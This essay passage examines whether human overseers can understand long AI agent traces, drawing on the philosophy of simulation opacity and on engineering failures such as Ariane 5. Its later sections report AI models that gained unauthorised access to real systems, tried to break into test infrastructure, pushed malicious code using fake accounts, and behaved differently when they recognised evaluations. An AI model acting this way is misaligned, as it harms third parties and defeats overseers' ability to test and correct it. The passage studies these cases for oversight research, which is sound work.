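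Reading every step of a trace also leaves the program's other possible runs unchecked. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that software differs from older scientific methods in how many conditional branches it contains, and that the resulting number of paths limits the usual techniques for correcting errors. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{30}$ possible paths, more than a billion, and a trace follows only one of them.

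### Steps that depend on one another

The number of pairs among 5,000 steps is

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 4{,}999}{2} = 12{,}497{,}500$$

If it takes 30 seconds to decide whether two steps conflict, checking every pair in a 5,000-step run takes about 104,000 hours, or about 60 years of work at 1,700 hours a year. Doubling the length of the run doubles the reading time but roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Some conflicts appear only when three steps are considered together, and the 5,000-step run has about 20.8 billion sets of three.

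Almost none of these pairs interact, so the figure is an upper limit. A sensible reader skips the pair in which step 12 creates a folder and step 4,310 renames a column, but it is hard to know which pairs to check. Suppose that at step 212 the agent fills in missing "last order" dates with 1 January 1970, a common default in computing, and that at step 3,900 it deletes customers who have ordered nothing for ten years, as the shop's privacy policy requires. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they delete every customer whose date was missing. To notice this, a reader who reaches step 3,900 after more than thirty hours has to remember step 212.

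Climate models are philosophers' main example of this kind of opacity. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that when such a model disagrees with the data, nobody can trace the failure to one part, so the model has to be accepted or rejected as a whole. They called this *confirmation holism*. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, lists the three features they blamed. In "fuzzy modularity", the parts of the model that simulate air, ocean and so on interact constantly, which makes it hard to define clean boundaries between them. A "kludge" is a botched piece of code that works up to a point, although nobody understands it well. "Generative entrenchment" means that a model inherits hard-to-change features from its predecessors.

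Tuning makes the problem worse. Clouds depend on processes too small for a global model to calculate, so modellers represent them by formulas with adjustable numbers, often more than two dozen, most of which have no clear physical meaning. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, describes how modellers adjust these numbers until the behaviour of the whole model looks right. In the process, errors in one place come to cancel errors in another. It then makes little sense to ask whether a single number is correct on its own, because it is correct only in combination with that model's other errors.

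Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the order system records every delivery two days late. Staff notice that the agent pays refunds after the deadline and, without finding the cause, tell it to use a limit of 28 days. The two errors cancel, and customers get exactly the 30 days the policy promises. Later, a careful reader sees "limit: 28 days" in a trace, compares it with the policy and corrects it to 30. The agent then pays refunds up to day 32, so correcting a step that was wrong on its own has made the whole system less accurate.

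Language-model agents are prone to fuzzy modularity because any earlier line in the text a model works from can affect any later one. If staff add a sentence to a customer-service agent's standing instructions after each complaint, those instructions will also collect kludges.

Still, Lenhard and Winsberg's conclusion may be too pessimistic even for climate models. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists do find the sources of errors, and suggests that they have a working knowledge of their models that they can't fully put into words. O'Loughlin recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile an "error repertoire" for later use. A harder case arose when several leading models gave implausible values for how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) examines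 whether scientists can repair such models piece by piece, and acknowledges that working out why they failed is not easy.

So when parts depend on each other, finding faults takes time and experienced people, but it isn't impossible. That experience is harder to gain with agents than with climate models. Climate modellers have worked with some of their code for decades, while a company may replace the model inside its agent several times in the period a person needs to learn how one model behaves.

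### Checking everything and still not knowing why

Beisbart imagines a scientist, Susan, who has none of these troubles. She knows every relevant detail of a huge simulation and has checked that each computation is correct. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but not see that the earlier value, together with two other variables above 0.1, is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

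Susan lacks understanding. Beisbart takes an account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, to understand why something happened, a person must know the explanation and also be able to work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different, and which facts would have led to a slightly different outcome.

HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, projected that average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know why it gave that figure, in the sense that they know the starting conditions and the model's equations and have good reason to think the program solves them properly. But they can't infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres instead.

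Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that competent scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition drops the demand to know every step. The simulation is still opaque to Susan, even though she knows every step. It would be much less opaque to somebody who knew few of the steps but could reliably predict how the model responds to changes.

Scientists can answer what-if questions by changing the input and running the program again, but Beisbart argues that this takes a lot of computing time. On one processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours to simulate each month, or 220 days to simulate 1990 to 2100. People also tend to learn the direction of an effect from repeated runs, such as more rain when some parameter goes up, and much less often its size.

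The objection is stronger for agents, because a refund takes only minutes to repeat. The shop would need a copy of its payment system in which no real money moves, and it would have to repeat each test several times because models choose their words partly at random. Its staff could then learn things about the agent that climate scientists can rarely learn about a climate model, but they would learn them from the repeated runs, not from the original trace.

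Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowing which general rule a system follows, *structural transparency* is knowing how its code carries out that rule, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion with particular data and hardware. A trace provides a good deal of run transparency. But why the agent pays the refunds it does is mostly a question about function, and many readable traces are compatible with several different rules. Winsberg's later definition of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) adopts for its own case, also concerns this gap between knowing what happened and knowing why. On that definition, climate models are somewhat opaque because the people who build them don't fully understand which features account for their successes and failures.

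### The same problem in mathematics

Descartes worried about long deductions in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in the 1620s. Each link in a deduction may be evident, but nobody can take in a long chain at a glance, so the reasoner has to trust memory for the earlier links. His remedy, which is reasonable for a chain of only a dozen links, was to run through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until memory has almost nothing left to do and one seems to see the whole at once.

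In *The Value of Science* (1905), Henri Poincaré compared the reader of a proof to a spectator at a chess game who knows how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal without understanding why the player chose it over other legal moves. Similarly, someone who has verified each inference in a proof may not understand why the proof takes those steps.

Computers then produced a proof that nobody could check by hand, even line by line. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a program to show that more than a thousand configurations had a property called reducibility. As Beisbart recounts, Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof is *surveyable* only if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, so this one isn't. Paul Teller objected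 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations, with a computer as their instrument.

O. Bradley Bassler later suggested that "surveyable" had been used in two senses. A proof is *locally* surveyable if people can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if they can take it in as a connected whole. Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour theorem is mainly that people can't check each step of its proof. Poincaré's spectator has only local surveyability, as does someone who has read all 5,000 steps of the database run.

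Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes much the same distinction for machine learning. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is *simulatable* if a person can work through the entire model from input to output in reasonable time. A formula that predicts house prices from five familiar quantities is both. With 5,000 familiar quantities it is still decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. Lipton argued that size alone can make even the models people usually call interpretable, such as decision trees, impossible to simulate. An agent's trace is close to decomposable. A fair test of whether someone can simulate the agent is to show them a new customer's message and ask what the agent will do.

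The comparison with mathematics is limited. A proof is valid if every step is valid, but a series of actions can break a refund policy even when each action complies on its own. A mathematician who can follow each step of a proof but not grasp the whole lacks insight, yet can still rely on the theorem, and programs can now check the steps. An overseer who can follow only the individual steps of an AI system may miss the fault itself.

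### Whether better engineering would remove it

Newman thinks that claims of essential opacity excuse bad software. He argues that when a large program is opaque, the cause is how people built it, above all their failure to divide it into manageable components at the design stage. Nobody can follow every possible path through a large program, but good design makes this unnecessary. Programmers who take short cuts to get a model running take on what software engineers call *technical debt*, which leads to errors and extra maintenance for as long as the program lasts.

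Newman's remedy would greatly reduce the 12.5 million pairs to check. Suppose the designers divide the database job into 50 modules of 100 steps, and the modules can affect each other only through short declared summaries. Each module has 4,950 pairs of steps, so there are 247,500 pairs within modules and 1,225 pairs of modules, which together make 2% of the original number. At 30 seconds each, one person could check them in about 15 months instead of 60 years, and a small team could do it in a few weeks.

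The saving depends on the modules staying separate. Lenhard illustrates the ideal with a parable by Herbert Simon, an early theorist of artificial intelligence and design. Two watchmakers build watches from 1,000 parts. One first makes stable groups of ten parts, so that an interruption destroys only the current group, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Lenhard doesn't think simulation models are much like watches, because modellers tune each part against the behaviour of the whole, which makes the groups depend on each other again. He also describes how, in the spring of 2014, the Red Bull Formula 1 team knew that a partial software update was making its engine perform badly, but couldn't trace the trouble to any particular setting.

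Durán and Formanek object to Newman on different grounds. They find his concerns reasonable, but point out that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately practise *information hiding*, which means designing a component to show its users what they need and hide details that are essential to its own workings. Durán and Formanek justify simulation results by the reliability of the process, which doesn't require surveying the steps.

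Newman could reasonably reply that if the hidden details don't matter to the user, they aren't "epistemically relevant elements", and hiding them creates no opacity in Humphreys's sense. But this assumes that the designers knew what would matter. At the shop, the order lookup's clean interface hid the fact that the lookup left out store credits, and that omission turned out to matter.

Newman also cites a study of a large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. This supports his advice to keep components separate, but it also suggests that faults between components tend to last even in ordinary software written by professionals. Newman seems right that most opacity from dependence is contingent, but he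 is too confident that good architecture gets rid of it.

### Degrees of opacity, and gaps no reader could fill

San Pedro argues that opacity is a matter of degree. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to the same person over time. On this view, opacity is essential because the person's nature sets a minimum below which no amount of learning can reduce it. People can do a lot to reduce opacity above that minimum.

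San Pedro's example is a pendulum. If $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ the length of the string, the motion follows

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

San Pedro treats this as a job for a computer, which approximates the motion numerically. For small swings, however, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, and putting $\theta$ in its place gives an equation that people can solve on paper. With $\theta_0$ for the starting angle of a pendulum released from rest, the solution is

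$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,t\right)$$

Anybody with some school mathematics can now answer what-if questions, which Beisbart's Susan could not do. For example, if a pendulum's string is four times as long, each swing takes twice as long.

The substitution makes the process transparent but less accurate, with an error of about half a percent at 10 degrees and 57% at 90 degrees. The transparency depended on someone narrowing the range of the process and knowing how far it was safe to do so. San Pedro considers the objection that this only moves the opacity into the expert's judgement, and does not entirely dismiss it.

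The shop could make the same trade-off. A fixed rule could handle refunds under €50 for customers with no earlier complaint, and any employee could predict its decisions. The agent would handle the remaining cases, which are also the ones where people most need to predict what it will do.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's shortcomings and isn't reduced when people overcome them. He thereby questions the assumption, shared by San Pedro, Humphreys and Newman, that opacity comes from shortcomings such as too little skill, poor practice or the limits of human nature.

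Even a perfect reader could not find the missing store credit in the refund trace, yet the repair was easy. This looks like a simple case of opacity that does not depend on the reader but is still easy to remove. Humphreys defines essential opacity only by the nature of the knower, so his definition gives no guidance on such cases.

Secrecy is another obstacle that better readers can't overcome. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts two kinds of AI system. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret. Forcing the owner to publish it would solve that. Some recent language models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even full access to such a model and its training logs doesn't settle how it behaves at other times. Rost's broader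 hypothesis, that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than their overseers, is based on one person's ratings of six cases.

### What is essential in an agent's run

Whether opacity in an agent's run is essential depends on its source and on who is trying to understand the run. The table gives separate answers for a single overseer and for an institution that can hire readers and change the system.

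| Source of opacity | One overseer | An institution |
|---|---|---|
| Too many steps | Essential once the run outpaces reading | Contingent: more readers, and pauses before risky actions |
| Steps that depend on one another | Essential in an unstructured run | Mostly contingent: modules and checks on totals, but extra readers help little |
| No grasp of why the whole works | Contingent for specific questions that a rerun can answer | The same, with more reruns; nobody has settled the general case |
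| Missing or secret records | Contingent, but outside the overseer's control | Contingent before the run, often beyond repair afterwards |

If there is too much for one person to read, an institution can hire more readers. Ten people can read 5,000 steps in a little over four hours, and they will have that time if the agent has to wait for them to finish before it deletes anything.

The same ten people help much less with dependence between steps. If each of them takes 500 consecutive steps, only about a tenth of all pairs of steps fall within one person's share. In the other nine tenths, the two steps go to different people. The shop would be repeating, among its own staff, the arrangement that let two agents pay for the same coffee machine. Scientific teams face this problem too. Beisbart mentions Cyrille Imbert's observation that experts from several fields often run a simulation together,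 and that expertise in one of the fields isn't enough to understand the whole.

Designers can reduce the dependence between steps before a run by separating the modules, and accountants can catch some of its effects afterwards by adding up what the agent paid. Both methods work for kinds of interaction that somebody has thought of. Checking an unstructured run for every possible conflict among three steps would take about 100,000 working years, and Durán and Formanek count as impossible anything that finite people can't do in finite time. By that standard, some of the opacity is essential even for a large institution.

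The failure to grasp why the whole works is the hardest to classify. Humphreys's conclusion about simulations also applies to the network's arithmetic, which no person or group will be able to follow. But Beisbart's definition allows people to understand a process at any level that lets them answer what-if questions, and for an agent there are two candidates. One is the written reasoning, provided that it really produces the behaviour. The other is a simplified theory that would let people answer such questions about the model within a known range, as the small-angle formula does for a pendulum. Nobody has such a theory for a whole agent, but nobody has shown that one is impossible, so the arguments don't establish that this opacity is essential.

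## The case that reliability can replace understanding of the whole

Nobody has a theory that predicts what a whole agent will do, but the shop may not need one to trust the agent's refunds. Durán and Formanek accept Humphreys's point that nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but they argue that scientists are still justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*.

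The argument that reliability can replace understanding is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

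Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They say that a scientist who uses a test to show that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that test. Those reasons will rest on other methods, which must be justified in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. With AI agents, the chain can be circular. The policy institute IAPS points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those same models. A misaligned model given this work could sabotage the tools meant to test it.

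### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, all external to the simulation's steps: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge.

Modellers *verify* a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and *validate* it by comparing its results with the world. To verify a simulated pendulum, they could run it with small swings and check the results against the simple formula that holds for small swings. To validate it, they could compare the results with film of a real pendulum, which would show whether leaving out air resistance matters.

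The shop can verify its scaffold in much the same way, for example by requesting a refund of €201 and checking whether the program blocks it. It can't verify the language model this way, because nobody has specified what the model should write in every situation. This gap is serious because Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge and often decisive. The shop can still validate the agent by having it decide 1,000 old requests that experienced staff have settled. But agents sometimes try to pass a test without doing the task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

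In robustness analysis, researchers compare models built in different ways. If the models agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of one design. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into regions linked by travel and left out most detail about who meets whom within each region. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The coarser simulation's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher, a difference the researchers could explain by its missing detail about contacts.

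The shop could give the same refund requests to agents built on different developers' models. Rewording the instructions wouldn't be enough, because the method requires real differences in structure. Agreement also gives no evidence about anything the versions have in common. Ajelli's two simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both. Likewise, agents from five developers would all pay for the coffee machine twice if they used the order lookup that leaves out store credits.

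Engineers also learn from past successes and failures. Someone simulating a computer network, for example, can draw on earlier simulations of ring or star networks. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Its examples of failures that programmers should learn from include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.

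For agents, the equivalent evidence is a record of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A record on this scale is valuable, but it only includes failures that the search could detect.

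Experts suggest a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range, and they can do this without understanding all of it. A physicist who knows the theory but has never seen the code counts as an expert, and so does a programmer who knows the code but little of the theory. At the shop, an accountant who knows nothing about language models may notice that refunds have reached 4% of sales because she knows they are usually about 2%. Durán and Formanek think expertise is rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. It matters more in climate science because data for validation are scarce.

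A high test score is therefore not enough. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 ID photos, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its verdicts, because the network has no connection to what researchers know about crime. This seems right, but it means the theory still requires a good deal of understanding. Even without following the network's calculations, a reliabilist has to know enough about crime to see that the task makes no sense.

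### Pin factories, markets and laboratories

Long before computers, people depended on processes that nobody could follow. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds this idea in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith wrote that the number of people whose work helps to supply an ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation". Schliesser contrasts this with Smith's pin factory, where part of the work takes place under one roof and somebody can watch each step.

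Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, took something like the factory as a model. In 1832, he described how Gaspard de Prony had organised people to calculate giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each person needed to understand only their own arithmetic, while a master mathematician could, at least in principle, survey the whole. Schliesser thinks this example helps explain why opacity was not a central topic in computing from the start.

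Schliesser is writing history and doesn't claim that markets are well supervised, but a defender of reliability can use the contrast. Nobody follows all the work behind a winter coat, but the buyer can return it, the shop can change suppliers, inspectors can test the cloth for toxic dyes, and a court can award damages. Auditors compare a firm's accounts with its bank statements without following every decision its staff made. Durán describes laboratory teams that use software modules other people wrote, instruments other people calibrated and statistical methods other people validated, and one member may notice what another overlooks. If these arrangements are enough to oversee factories and laboratories, it is hard to see why one person should have to understand an agent's whole run.

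The comparison has limits. People in a supply chain can refuse an order that looks wrong, and courts can hold them responsible for what they did. Their mistakes are also partly independent, while a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. The argument works best where an institution can check outcomes without relying on the people or machines that produced them, as the shop's accountant can by finding the double refund from the payments and credits alone.

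### Conditions the record doesn't cover

A track record is only evidence about conditions like those in which people collected it. Suppose the agent has handled $n$ refunds and staff have found no errors. If every refund has the same unknown chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, so at the usual 95% level of confidence

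$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

After 4,000 refunds without an error, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.075%, or fewer than three wrong refunds a day at its current volume. But this estimate holds only if future requests resemble past ones, so the shop can't rely on it on the first day of a product recall, when thousands of customers report a fault the agent has never handled.

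Durán's own example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, though reports suggest IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

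*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises two further problems for medical AI: the data can shift, and developers update the model. After an update, doctors may be relying on the good record of a system they no longer use.

Durán answers that reliability is a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. It may hold only locally, and people should withdraw their trust if failures continue. Evidence about how engineers built and maintain a system can also support trust in cases that haven't come up yet.

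This is a good answer if somebody can specify the appropriate range. The shop can list its products, its refund limits and the languages its customers write in, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer models it covers. It also concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which matters a lot because developers build each new model to do things the previous ones couldn't.

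### When the result is an action

A scientist who doubts a forecast can ignore it, but an AI agent may have already sent a payment by the time anyone doubts its decision. Computational reliabilism is a theory about when to believe results, and even a justified belief in a result doesn't give people the power to change it. The AI Security Institute says people need to know that AI systems are doing what people intend, and to be able to intervene when they aren't.

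During AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though this caused no real-world harm. AISI (2026) concluded that a testing environment must prevent harm whether or not the models being tested behave as expected. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes it then made: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs them.

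A reliabilist can reply that people can add ways to intervene separately, since none of them requires anyone to understand why the model did what it did. Durán already counts missing safeguards as a sign of unreliability. The Therac-25, for example, had cryptic error messages, operators who weren't trained to respond to them, and no backup to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

The reply is more convincing about stopping a system than about correcting it. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, computational reliabilism implies that the doctor should defer to the system if it is more reliable. But then the doctor would never have a reason to override it, and the right to do so would be worthless. The paper concludes that the theory cannot yet resolve such disagreements.

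The doctor needs some reason to think a case is unusual before overriding a generally reliable system. Durán discusses a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care that hospitals give these patients. A doctor who knows this would rightly ignore the rating when deciding whom to admit. Knowing this takes only a little understanding, but the system's good overall record doesn't provide it.

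### Systems that recognise a test

A system's record of reliability is misleading if the system behaves differently when it expects a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology studies, where people change their behaviour when they know they are being studied. A model might deliberately underperform on a test, or seem more cooperative than it would be in ordinary use.

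*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by AISI on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and added that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

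Suppose the shop stages 1,000 refund requests and its agent handles them all correctly. The formula above puts the error rate below 0.3%. But if the agent recognised 960 of them as tests and took extra care with those, only the other 40 show how it ordinarily works, and the limit rises to 7.5%. This is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may act the same way regardless.

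cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving consistently whether or not one expects a test. An aware but invariant model would still build up a sound record. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for awareness in its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

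Without such estimates, good results are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

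Reliabilists can point out that bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Tests can therefore still show that a system is unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence that it is reliable, which the reliabilist must show to justify trust.

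Overseers can also build the record from real use. The shop could recheck a random sample of last week's refunds, which the agent had no particular reason to think were tests. This works well for frequent, minor errors that somebody can detect afterwards. But overseers can't use this method to learn whether an agent would sabotage a power grid, because the first failure would already be a disaster.

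Testers can also look for evaluation awareness directly. *monitoring monitorability* describes how the chain of thought can reveal whether a model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently as a result. IAPS recommends that developers keep such reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from it. But trust in a model's track record then depends on the readable steps that reliability was supposed to replace. Reading those steps may not be enough either, since *where we are on evaluation awareness* also describes a Mythos model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers discovered this only by examining the model's internal workings.

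### Five questions that divide the positions

The three positions disagree on five questions. Does verifying every part of an engineered system make the whole safe? Does the same hold when the parts are the steps of an AI agent? Do people find the fault when they can see every step? Is the written reasoning an accurate account of what produced the behaviour? Can people check a long chain of steps indirectly if nobody can grasp it as a whole? The strong form of the case for readable steps requires the answer to the first four to be yes, at least for the systems it covers. People who think the whole can stay opaque even when each step is readable expect the answer to the first two to be no. The reliabilist position depends mostly on the answer to the last being yes.

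## Whether checked parts make a safe whole: failures in engineered systems

Engineers were combining checked parts into larger systems long before anyone read an AI agent's trace, and they investigate expensive failures thoroughly. Two lost spacecraft, a Wi-Fi protocol and three server programs had all passed careful checks, which were mainly tests and reviews for the spacecraft and included mathematical proofs for the protocol and the server programs.

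### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, took its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had tested the system rigorously, under environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5. They had also searched its software for operations that could raise an exception, the signal a program gives when it can't carry out an instruction. Seven variables could have been too large for the format the program converted them to. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

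On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. A number produced by a routine that served no purpose in flight led to the explosion.

1. The routine aligned the unit with gravity and with north before launch, but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it.
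2. The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became much larger.
3. The program tried to convert the value from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one that can't hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large, and it was one of the three that the engineers had left unprotected.
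4. The unit's specification required it to shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit, which ran the same software, shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
5. As it failed, the active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles all the way over, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
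6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The false assumption was that horizontal bias would stay small. It had done so on every Ariane 4 flight, but nobody appears to have checked the assumption against the path Ariane 5 would fly. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit included it. The designers also wrongly assumed that exceptions would come from random hardware faults, which made the consequences worse. A backup running identical software protects against those faults, but not against an error in the software.

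Simulations of the whole flight could have exposed the problem. The project originally planned to include the real units in them, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it reasoned that the units should already count as fully qualified on their own. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual flight path.

### Mars Polar Lander

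NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, describes several checks on this mechanism. Engineers tested the unfolding of the legs in June 1997 and reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. They simulated a sensor stuck in the "on" position, and the software correctly ignored it. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. After correcting the wiring, the team pushed up on the footpads and saw the software register a touchdown, but did not repeat the unfolding test.

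Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. It was not designed to send data during the descent, so the investigation board had to infer the cause, but it had little doubt about it. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt probably made at least one sensor give a false touchdown signal for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and stored a touchdown result after two positive readings in a row. At 40 metres, where it was supposed to start using the sensors, the software checked whether any of them was stuck. The false signal had stopped by then, so the sensors passed. But the touchdown result was still stored, so the software shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

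The touchdown code was correct only if two positive readings in a row always meant that a leg had reached the ground. Tests of the legs had already shown otherwise, with false signals lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. The requirements for the lander as a whole prohibited any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit later changed to 40 metres. The rule was partly meant to guard against such signals, but it didn't mention them. When engineers wrote the detailed software requirements, they carried over the neighbouring rules and left this one out. So the sensors probably behaved as they had in tests, and the software met its detailed requirements.

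JPL had another chance to catch the fault before the landing, when a team of more than 50 senior experts listed early engine shutdown as a possible failure. The contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. The fault, which took one line of code to repair, came to light when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a simulated touchdown button too early, let go of it, and later saw the engines stop.

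### The gap in the WPA2 proof

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. A device and a router first exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, five researchers proved that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages or replays them. WPA2 then encrypts each packet using the key and a number called a *nonce*, which it takes from a counter that goes up with every packet. Separate proofs showed that this encryption is secure as long as the same nonce is never used twice with the same key.

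In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to make the nonces repeat. An attacker blocks the device's last message, so the router receives no reply and resends its own previous message. The device then reinstalls the same key, which resets the nonce counter to zero. The attacker can then decrypt traffic.

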